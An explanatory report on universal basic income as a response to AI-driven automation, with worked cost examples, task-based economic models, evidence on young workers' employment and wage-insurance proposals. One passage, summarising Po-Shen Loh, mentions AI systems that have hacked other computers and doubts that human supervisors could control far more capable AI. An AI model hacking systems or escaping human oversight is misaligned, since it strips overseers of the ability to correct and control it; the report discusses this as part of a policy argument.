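# Universal basic income as a response to automation, and whether it would support pure mathematics and other research done for its own sake

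## What is a universal basic income, and what links it to automation and pure mathematics?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every individual, rich or poor, working or not. Similar proposals go back at least to 1797, when Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen who reached adulthood. Paine and later advocates thought that everyone has a claim on the wealth that people produce in common or inherit from earlier generations. In the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?*, the political theorist Juliana Bidadanure attributes the idea's revival around 2016 mainly to a different motive, the fear that machines will displace workers. Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were both promoting some form of universal payment.

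Pure mathematics is linked to basic income and automation because writers who imagined a world with less work had to say what people would do instead, and scientific research was one of their favourite answers. That answer looks less simple now that AI does research too. In July 2026 an AI model resolved a problem that had been open since 1939, as Roytburg reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026).

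The usual definition of a basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network, or BIEN, a charity that brings together researchers and campaigners. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five characteristics:

- **Periodic.** People receive it at regular intervals, for example every month. Paine's lump sum fails this test.
- **Cash.** Recipients decide what to buy. Food parcels and vouchers do not count.
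- **Individual.** Each person has their own payment, so a spouse with no earnings does not depend on the other's.
- **Universal.** Everyone gets it.
- **Unconditional.** There is no means test, and no duty to work or to show willingness to work.

The list does not include an amount. Torry, in *Basic Income* (2024), points out that the definition also leaves open who belongs to "all" and how often "periodic" is. Payments of $50 a month and $2,000 a month both qualify, so a claim that "UBI works" or "UBI is unaffordable" means little without a stated amount.

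### One household under four schemes

People often use the name "universal basic income" for schemes that lack one or more of the five characteristics. The differences can be illustrated with a household of two adults in their forties who have no children. One earns $40,000 a year and the other earns nothing. This example ignores existing taxes and benefits.

Under a UBI of $12,000 a year each, funded by a 30% tax on earnings, the couple receives $24,000 and pays $12,000 in tax. If the earner then loses the job, the couple no longer pays the tax and still receives the $24,000, without having to apply for anything.

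Under a negative income tax, the government guarantees an income to people who earn nothing and withdraws part of it as they earn more. The economist Milton Friedman proposed it in 1962. *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy* (Moffitt, 2003) gives the formula as B = G − tY, where B is the benefit, G the guarantee, t the rate of withdrawal and Y the recipient's earnings. With a guarantee of $24,000 and a rate of 30%, the couple gets 24,000 − 0.3 × 40,000, or $12,000, the same amount the UBI left them after tax. In a passage that appears in the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017), Friedman called a basic income "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax", provided that a tax on all earnings goes with it.

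The practical difference is that the office paying a negative income tax needs an up-to-date figure for earnings, usually a couple's joint income. Ontario's pilot of the late 2010s worked this way, paying couples up to C$24,027 a year, less half of what they earned. The province called it a basic income, but according to an explainer on the LSE's blog it was not one, because the payments were neither individual nor unconditional.

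A means-tested guaranteed income pays money with no conditions attached, but only to people whose income is below a set limit. Cook County, which contains Chicago, gave $500 a month for two years to 3,250 families, which it chose by lottery. The income limit for a household of two was $45,775 when applications opened in 2022, so this couple could have entered the lottery, but not if they had earned $46,000. The City of Evanston's *Guaranteed Income Program 2026* (2026) requires applicants to have a low income and also to have a young child or be at least 55, so the couple would not qualify.

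Under a job guarantee, the government promises a job, usually at a fixed wage, to anyone who wants one, instead of a cash payment. If the job pays $15 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, someone with no other earnings would make $30,000 by taking it and nothing by declining it. The program would support someone who wanted to spend the year on number theory only if the government counted that as a job.

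| Scheme | Household income when one partner earns $40,000 | Household income when neither has an ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| UBI of $12,000 each, 30% tax | $52,000 | $24,000 |
| Negative income tax, $24,000 guarantee, 30% rate | $52,000 | $24,000 |
| Means-tested guaranteed income, $500 a month per household | $46,000 | $6,000 |
| Job guarantee at $30,000 a job | $70,000 if the other partner takes a job, otherwise $40,000 | $60,000 if both take jobs, otherwise $30,000 or nothing |

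The last two rows omit the taxes that would pay for the schemes, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show why people worried about automation care which scheme they get, because the right-hand column describes a household that machines have put out of work.

### Gross and net cost

Most disagreements about the cost of a UBI come from confusing its gross cost with its net cost. The gross cost is the sum of all the payments. The net cost is that sum minus the extra tax that recipients pay to fund their own payments. A country of four people with a UBI of $12,000 and a 30% tax on all income can illustrate the difference.

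| Income | Payment | Tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |

The gross cost is $48,000, and the tax raises exactly that. But the person on $40,000 pays $12,000 in tax and gets it all back, and the person on $100,000 pays $30,000 and gets $12,000 back. The net cost is the $18,000 that moves from one person to another. In general, a person breaks even at an income equal to the payment divided by the tax rate, here 12,000 / 0.3 = 40,000. When a flat tax on all income raises exactly enough to cover the payments, that break-even point is also the average income.

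The gap between gross and net cost can be wider in real countries. In the United States, a UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child would cost $4.86 trillion gross. BIEN's *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967–2024* (2026) puts the net cost at about $784 billion a year, or 2.67% of national output.

Supporters like the net figure because it is lower, and it is the right measure of redistribution, but it is a poor guide to tax rates. In the country of four, the net cost is about 11% of total income, yet everyone loses 30 cents of each extra dollar they earn.

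A payment that goes only to the poor can leave everyone with the same amount of money as a universal one. The economist Greg Mankiw offered a conference a choice between two such plans, which York describes for the Tax Foundation. One plan pays $1,000 a month to people with no income, withdraws 20 cents for each dollar they earn, and taxes income above $60,000 a year at 20%. The other pays $1,000 a month to everybody and taxes all income at 20%. Someone earning $100,000 a year pays $8,000 under the targeted plan. Under the universal plan, the same person pays $20,000 and receives $12,000, which is also a net payment of $8,000. The two plans match at every other income as well. In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich* (2020), Mankiw grants that the targeted plan has lower taxes but replies, in effect, that this does not matter, since each person ends up with the same amount of money under either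 plan. The equivalence assumes that everyone entitled to the targeted payment claims it and that the office paying it always knows their current income.

### Pure mathematics, and what counts as a hobby

Pure mathematics is the study of questions that arise within mathematics itself, such as how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Applied mathematics starts with problems from other fields, such as physics, engineering or finance. The distinction is loose, because pure mathematics can turn out to have practical uses. In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for his field, but cryptographers have since used it to build public-key encryption.

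Non-instrumental research is research that people pursue for understanding or beauty, without a practical use in view. The term describes the aim of the research and not its results, because, as Hardy's case shows, such research may still turn out to be useful. The mathematician Collas, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), argues that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, not the accumulation of results. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026), puts more weight on beauty, which he thinks number theory would have had even if cryptography had never existed.

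In this report, a person's mathematics is a "hobby" if nobody pays them for it and they do it because they want to. The word implies no criticism. Pierre de Fermat earned his living in the law, so his number theory was a hobby, and it was some of the best mathematics of the seventeenth century. Darwin lived on private wealth. Barak's Windows on Theory essay gives both men as examples of how people supported themselves in science, and dates state pay for pure research only from the royal academies and research universities of the seventeenth century onwards.

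On this definition, someone who proves theorems all day on a research grant is a professional, but someone who does the same work while living on a UBI is a hobbyist, because the government would pay them the same amount whatever they did.

### Leisure, curiosity and income without jobs

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes connected automation with pursuits that have no economic purpose. Writing during a slump, he warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years, living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher, and three hours of work a day would satisfy most people's need to be busy. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its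 freedom. Keynes hoped that people would come to "prefer the good to the useful", but he also dreaded the prospect, because the idle rich of his time had mostly used their freedom badly.

Keynes expected growth to lift more and more people out of need and wanted them to share the remaining work. His essay contains no plan for paying anyone, and he did not ask what would happen if the owners of the machines kept the proceeds.

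Two years later, in *In Praise of Idleness*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell linked shorter working hours to research. He imagined an invention that lets pin makers double their output when the world already has enough pins. A sensible society would halve everyone's hours, he wrote, but ours keeps half the workers on full time and dismisses the rest. Russell argued that if four hours of work a day entitled people to the necessities of life, everyone with scientific curiosity could indulge it. He guessed that at least one per cent would spend their free time on something of public importance, and that they would be more original because their living would not depend on the approval of "elderly pundits". He thought the old leisure class had produced science very wastefully, with one Darwin to tens of thousands of fox-hunting gentlemen. He considered universities an improvement, though they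 tended to discourage unusual lines of research.

The one per cent is an unsupported guess. Russell was also not proposing a UBI in 1932, since he held that it is unjust for a person to consume more than they produce. He had come closer in 1918, in *Science and Art Under Socialism*, a chapter of *Roads to Freedom*. There he considered a "vagabond's wage", enough to exist on but not for luxury, which people would get whether they worked or not. He preferred it to a committee of eminent judges who would license artists and revoke the licences of those who stopped pleasing them. He admitted that too many vagabonds might become a burden on the workers, but doubted that many people would choose to live so simply. He had mainly artists in mind. Most scientists of the day lived by teaching and did research in their spare time, and Russell saw no great harm in that as long as the teaching hours stayed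 moderate.

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on automation by computers and self-regulating machines, which it called cybernation. The committee reasoned that wages not only reward work but also give people the means to buy what the economy produces. If machines make the goods and fewer people earn wages, the goods go unsold while the jobless stay poor. The committee therefore urged the country to give every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they had a job. It expected teaching, learning and other activities "commonly thought of as non-economic" to absorb much of the freed time.

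The memorandum's forecast was wrong. The committee saw no prospect of significant job growth in private business, but American employment had more than doubled by 2025. The argument about what to do if jobs disappear does not depend on when that happens, which is why it sounds familiar in 2026. The committee was divided about work. It asked for at least $2 billion a year of public works during the transition, at 150,000 to 200,000 jobs per billion, but two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected that such measures belonged to the age of scarcity.

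### Would and should

This history raises two questions. Is a UBI a good response to lost work? And would anyone pay for research done for its own sake, either through a UBI that gives people time to do it or through salaries and grants alongside the UBI?

Predicting whether a basic income would support pure mathematics is different from justifying public support for it. Russell's one per cent is a prediction, and researchers could test it by giving people money and observing how they spend their time. Such an experiment cannot settle Barak's view that curiosity-driven science is good in itself, which is a justification. Someone who accepts that view still has to explain why taxpayers who do not care about number theory should help pay for it. Whether funding is justified also does not determine whether it continues, since a parliament may cut a mathematics budget it had good reason to keep,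 or keep paying out of habit after the reasons no longer apply.

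## Is AI reducing the need for human labour?

So far, AI seems to have reduced demand mainly for young people starting out in occupations where it can do much of the work. It has not caused mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026. Economists disagree much more about the future, especially about how fast machines will take over tasks and whether any will be left for people.

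### The task model

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. For example, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides the teaching of economics into tasks such as planning lectures, preparing slides, answering questions and grading problem sets.

If software takes over grading at a university, the university needs fewer hours of work to teach the same number of students. This is the displacement effect. But teaching also becomes cheaper, so the university may admit more students and then need more people to lecture and answer questions. This is the productivity effect. The software may also create new tasks for people, such as checking its marks, which economists call reinstatement. Wages fall if displacement outweighs the other two effects. The worst case for workers is a machine that is barely cheaper than they are, because it displaces them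 with little productivity gain to offset the loss.

Korinek and Suh turn this into a mathematical model. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do everything below a threshold that rises over time. They also assume that tasks are complements, meaning that the economy cannot easily make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Let s be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the stock of machines, and set the supply of labour at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is

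Y = 1 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²)

and the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. The formula holds until s reaches K/(K + 1). Beyond that point, some people do work that machines could do equally well, and output is simply K + 1. The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output (K = 4) | Wage (K = 4) | Labour share (K = 4) | Wage if K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
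| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% | 1.55 |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% | 3.54 |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% | 6.19 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 6.25 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |

With four units of machines, automation first raises the wage and then lowers it. The wage is back at its starting point when machines can do 80% of tasks, because there are too many people for the 20% that only people can do. If investment raises the stock of machines to 16 units (last column), labour is still scarce at 80% automation and the wage is 6.25. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But once machines can do everything, the wage drops to 1.00 regardless of how many machines there are.

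The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, falls more easily than wages do, because output only has to grow faster than total pay. As automation rises from 20% to 50% in the table, wages rise substantially but the labour share drops from 98% to 80%, which matters for a government that relies on taxing wages. However, a falling labour share in real statistics is weak evidence of automation. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, cites work by the economist Matthew Rognlie showing that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and firms' mark-ups.

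Optimists usually point out that past inventions created jobs nobody had foreseen. Korinek and Suh doubt that this will continue indefinitely, arguing that a new job is usually a new combination of old mental operations. Writing prompts for an AI model, for example, involves defining a goal, drafting, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before such models existed. If machines can already do the operations that make up a new job, they can do the job too.

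So the long-run outcome depends on whether the difficulty of human tasks has a limit. If it has none, and enough hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, which assumes no limit, output grows about 2% a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). If the human brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening in 20 years and in five, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth is up to ten times faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another scenario, AI automates many office tasks quickly and then meets a long series of harder ones. Wages collapse again, but recover once investment has caught up.

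### If AI can do every task

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines the limiting case in more detail. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. People can still earn a living in this economy, because computing power is scarce and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. If $15,000 of computing a year can do a translator's work, no employer will pay a human translator $20,000.

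The ceiling does not rise as the economy grows. If an economy has 100 units of computers and 100 workers, each of whom saves one unit of computing power, labour's share of income is 100/(100 + 100), or 50%. If the stock of computers grows to 9,900 units, the share falls to 1%, although each worker earns the same as before. Restrepo concludes that the labour share tends to zero and that nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

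By Restrepo's figures, this is not imminent. He puts the world's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate. Eight billion human brains would total nearly 10²⁵ operations a second, even at 10¹⁵ each, the lowest value he uses. The gap may be much smaller in practice, because capacity has grown since 2023 and a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do a given job.

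A common objection is that people could specialise in whatever AI is relatively worst at. This is the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Restrepo replies that this fails for "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The number of people is fixed, so any bottleneck work done by people alone would hold back the rest of the economy. AI therefore ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. People may keep "supplementary" work to themselves, which for Restrepo includes the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. The ceiling on pay still applies, because if their pay rose above the cost of automation, someone would automate the work.

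Restrepo also proves that total wages in this economy never fall below their level before AI. This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with workers and no machines. In the table above, the wage under full automation is also no lower than it was with no machines, but it is far below the peak. Workers today already use a great deal of machinery, so the comparison with the peak is closer to their situation.

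Both models could be wrong about what customers want. The economist Adam Ozimek, whose argument Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 445*, thinks some jobs will survive even if AI can do every job, because people like dealing with other people. Restrepo answers that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system equalled the best in the world and was available at any hour. He may be right about therapists, but it is less clear that he is right about priests or judges, because some people will not accept a machine in those roles however good it is. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that, if there are enough of them, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

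Restrepo finds that wages during the transition to full automation depend on what limits its pace. If the main constraint is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages rise. If it is the discovery of new methods, each discovery can abruptly cut pay for everyone with a particular skill, while people whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a large premium for a time.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

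The best-known evidence that AI already affects employment comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used these records to compare occupations by how much of their work generative AI could do. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms.

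Their update a year later, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), puts the gap at 19% in June 2026. It uses a different measure, which gives a gap of 15% for July 2025, so the gap grew by four percentage points over the year, not six. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The change comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

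Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This produces a 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), but it does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a junior programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other, so the gap can widen without any rise in unemployment.

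It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates. It has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, as the original 13% did, also now depend more on the exact method. Other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so AI cannot explain a decline that had already begun. There is fairly strong evidence that young people's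 prospects in these occupations have worsened. AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributed.

Studies of what happens inside firms are more reassuring. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers whose employers adopted chatbots mostly moved to new tasks and kept their jobs, according to *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* on the economics blog Noahpinion. The blog also cites a survey of firms that use AI, in which 10% said AI did a task that an employee used to do and 11% said it introduced a task that nobody had been doing. In the terms of the task model, displacement and reinstatement were about equally common. However, the survey counts firms, and a task that AI took over may have occupied many more people than a new one does. The blog also cites a study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), which found that companies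 tend to hire when they adopt more AI. That could be because AI makes them more productive or because growing companies are more likely to buy it, and some of the extra jobs may replace jobs at competitors.

### Employment totals and layoff counts

Official statistics cover the whole economy, but they do not identify causes. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The loss is smaller than the survey's usual sampling error, so employment was roughly flat. The unemployment rate has been below 5% since September 2021. These figures rule out mass displacement up to now. They would not reveal a modest effect on one age group, and the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work or gone back to college.

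Every month, the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's latest figures, lists 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (BenefitsPRO, 2025). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5% to 21%, partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, as Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*.

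The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. It was 15,341 in March, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. In October it was about 1,300, and in November it was 20,992, or 28% of that month's total. The November cuts came largely from outside the technology industry. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, points to insurers and makers of consumer products that now tie automation to long-term plans. One of them, Procter & Gamble, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

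These counts are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated. They record announced cuts, some of which take years to carry out or are never completed. They also depend on the reasons employers give. A company may cite AI rather than admit to investors that it hired too many people, which could inflate the count, while a company worried about its reputation may leave AI out. Above all, the counts miss jobs that employers never advertise, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the effect in reduced hiring. Even at face value, 142,393 cuts are only about one in 1,100 of the economy's roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

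Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, said AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over the next 15 years and that a similar number of new ones may appear, as Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work*. The losses would average about 53,000 a year in a country with some 46 million workers. They would fall heavily on banking, insurance and business services, and a 55-year-old bank clerk may not be able to take a new job in another field. A forecast like this also depends on reinstatement continuing to keep pace with displacement, an assumption that Korinek and Suh question.

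### Slow organisations and human supervisors

Change may be gradual, partly because organisations adapt slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results people can check and how well it does on open-ended ones.

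This argument fits the combination of very capable models and 4% unemployment, but it concerns the speed of change and is compatible with Restrepo's end point. AI can also affect employment before existing organisations adapt. An employer can stop recruiting juniors without reorganising anything, which may be why the youngest workers are affected first. New firms can also build their operations around AI from the start. Wossnig suggests this is already happening in software, where AI has begun to do whole jobs instead of assisting people in otherwise ordinary firms.

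The mathematician Po-Shen Loh expects a shortage of workers. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. He observes that no intelligent species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, and concludes that humans should not hand theirs to AI. Older software followed instructions people had written, but nobody fully understands how the newest AI systems work, and some have already hacked other computers. So every point where AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water, needs a human expert in charge. Loh thinks there will be far more of these posts than people to fill them, and that either AI companies will slow down until there are enough supervisors or disasters will force them to.

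If Loh is right, the problem a basic income would address will not arise. His axiom is a value judgement that most people would probably share, though he acknowledges that not everyone does. The later steps of his argument are weaker.

Loh's observation about species partly undermines his argument. If more capable beings do not submit to less capable ones, even a large number of human supervisors may be unable to control a far more capable AI. Loh would have to answer that AI development will stay slow enough for people to steer it. The jobs would then depend on slow development, so they cannot also be the reason to expect it.

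The number of supervisory jobs depends on how much work one person can oversee. If one expert with good tools can supervise work that used to occupy 20 people, everyone keeps a job only if the amount of such work grows twentyfold. AI can also help monitor other AI, which would further reduce the number of supervisors unless the law required a human at each point. With such a law, these would be nostalgic jobs in Korinek and Suh's sense, and enough of them could support wages.

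Someone also has to pay the supervisors. A company that doesn't employ them has lower costs than competitors that do, and if its AI contaminates a river, other people bear much of the harm. Disasters may lead to regulation, as Loh expects, but regulators could impose technical standards or liability instead of requiring human supervisors. The economist Filipe Campante argues more narrowly in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (2026) that experts can become more valuable if people need to understand what AI has done before they can use it. This is plausible for a new drug or a bridge design, but many customers will accept a result that works without understanding it.

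Finally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers, especially experienced ones, which gives Loh some support. But people become experts by first working in junior jobs, and employers in exposed occupations are now hiring fewer people for those jobs.

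## Is a payment to everyone a good remedy for work lost to AI?

The answer depends mainly on how much work disappears. If AI displaces a minority of workers, a UBI is a poor way to compensate them, because most of the money goes to people who still have jobs and the displaced recover only a small part of their pay. If most people can no longer earn a living, a UBI is much easier to defend, because the usual forms of help are designed for people who can find another job.

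### The case for paying everyone

Most people of working age live on wages, which spread income fairly widely because everyone has one brain and can't acquire more. Ownership is far more concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If full automation moves nearly all income to the owners of computers, as Restrepo expects, wages will no longer be the main way people get a share of what the economy produces, and a UBI could take over that role.

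A UBI also removes the need to decide who has lost work to AI. Suppose a bank closes 30 branches, installs an AI system to answer customers and moves some office work abroad, all in the same year. Nobody can say which of these changes led to a particular clerk's layoff, and the bank's own explanation may be self-serving. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, expect it to be especially hard to separate AI from other causes because it affects the whole economy. This is a good reason not to limit help to people who lost work to AI, but a weaker reason to pay everybody, since ordinary unemployment insurance already covers laid-off workers whatever the cause.

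The hardest people to identify are those who never got the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers in exposed occupations were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them. A scheme that replaces part of a lost wage gives nothing to a graduate who has never had a job, but a UBI would pay that graduate. This is probably the best argument for a universal payment under present conditions.

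Supporters also say that a UBI arrives without delay or stigma. If the government has already set one up, people who lose a job don't have to apply for anything. Stigma is harder to judge. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, whose study Dynan and colleagues cite, found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job reported no change. The researchers' explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to work. A UBI might bring the same relief if people came to see it as something like a pension, but they might see it as welfare instead.

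A writer for the Hoover Institution objects that a large UBI would lead millions of people never to work, and that everyone else would lose what those people would have produced. The size of that loss depends on how much people cut back, which the cash trials can test, and on what AI can do. In Restrepo's model of full automation, a person's work adds only as much as the computing power it saves, so society loses little if that person doesn't work. The objection is much stronger today, when hospitals and builders still need people.

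### Compensation or dividend

Supporters give two reasons for paying everyone. One is that people who lost work to AI should be compensated. The other is that everyone is owed a dividend, because AI companies built their products from knowledge that people produced in common. Santens (2026) takes the second view in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, arguing that everyone who has ever lived helped to train AI.

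Compensation should go to people who lost something, with more for those who lost more, whereas a dividend should go to everyone and depend on how much wealth there is to share.

A UBI compensates poorly for lost wages. A clerk who loses a $60,000 wage gets back a fifth of it from a UBI of $12,000 a year. A colleague who kept the same job also receives $12,000, so the payment alone leaves them $60,000 apart. The tax that funds the UBI narrows this gap. At the 30% tax rate on earnings used in the earlier household example, the colleague has $54,000 after tax and the UBI, which is $42,000 more than the clerk's $12,000.

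The table below shows the first-year incomes of four people under different schemes. Only the UBI row includes the taxes that pay for the scheme.

| Scheme | Clerk who moves straight to a $40,000 job | Clerk who finds no job | Colleague who keeps a $60,000 job | Graduate whom nobody hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| UBI of $12,000, 30% tax | $40,000 | $12,000 | $54,000 | $12,000 |
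| Unemployment insurance, half pay for 26 weeks | $40,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Wage insurance for half the gap | $50,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Job guarantee at $30,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The clerk who takes the $40,000 job has lost a third of their pay to AI but gets no net help from the UBI, because $40,000 is the break-even income, at which tax and payment cancel out.

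The clerk who finds no job is better off at first with unemployment insurance, which pays $15,000 over six months, or less in a state with a low cap, while a UBI pays $6,000. But unemployment insurance then stops, and 15 months after the job loss the UBI has paid as much. So a UBI compares better with unemployment insurance for people who are out of work for years and for people who never had a job to lose.

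The dividend argument doesn't depend on people having lost work. In the most severe scenario in Dynan and colleagues' paper, after 30 years AI has raised national output by 35% and reduced the number of workers by 6%, and all the extra income has gone to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. A UBI would be wasteful as compensation, because about 16 people would still have jobs for every one who had lost work. But most of those 16 would have gained nothing from three decades of rapid growth, so someone who thinks they are owed a share has a reason to pay them as well.

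The appeal to shared knowledge also has problems. A bakery depends on knowledge from earlier generations too, so if shared knowledge creates a claim on profits, the claim covers far more than AI. The people whose writing trained AI models live all over the world, but an American dividend would pay only Americans. The argument also doesn't establish how large the payment should be. It might justify $300 a year or $30,000, depending on how much of AI's profit comes from shared knowledge and how much from the companies' own work.

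Santens grants that contributions were unequal. He thinks a worker whose emails and reports trained the system that replaced them has a stronger claim than other people. That seems right, but it supports an extra payment to displaced workers, which a flat UBI does not provide.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If it covers half the gap, a clerk who moves from $60,000 to $40,000 receives $10,000.

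Wage insurance is much cheaper than a UBI because it pays only people who have lost income. If ten clerks in an office of 100 move to $40,000 jobs, wage insurance costs $100,000 a year. A UBI of $12,000 for all 100 costs $1.2 million gross, and 90% of that goes to people who kept their jobs. Taxes can recover the money from those 90, but the same tax also takes $12,000 from each clerk who moved.

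The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Its authorization has lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, cited by Dynan and colleagues, estimate that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. A related study found no notable difference in long-run earnings. That is mildly reassuring, because economists had worried that wage insurance would encourage people to settle for bad jobs and stay in them.

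The payment may also seem unfair. If two people do the same $40,000 job, only the one who used to earn $60,000 gets the extra $10,000. This is easier to accept if workers pay premiums for it, as with fire insurance, than if it comes from general taxation.

The more serious limit, shown in the table, is that wage insurance pays nothing to the clerk who finds no job or to the graduate. It works only if people who lose their jobs to AI can find other jobs, even if those jobs are worse.

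### What company heads and politicians propose

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats basic income as a last resort. He would start by collecting better data on job losses and giving employers and workers incentives to preserve employment, such as wage insurance, training grants and tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs. He expects long-term income support to be necessary only if the loss of work is large and permanent. He names UBI as one form of this support and suggests funding it from taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

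Amodei describes wage insurance that would pay the whole difference between the old and new salaries, which is more generous than the old trade program. The clerk with the $40,000 job would be back at $60,000. However, the clerk would receive the same total with any job paying less than $60,000, and would have no immediate financial reason to prefer a $55,000 job to a $40,000 one. If the insurance covered half the gap, the clerk would keep 50 cents of each extra dollar earned.

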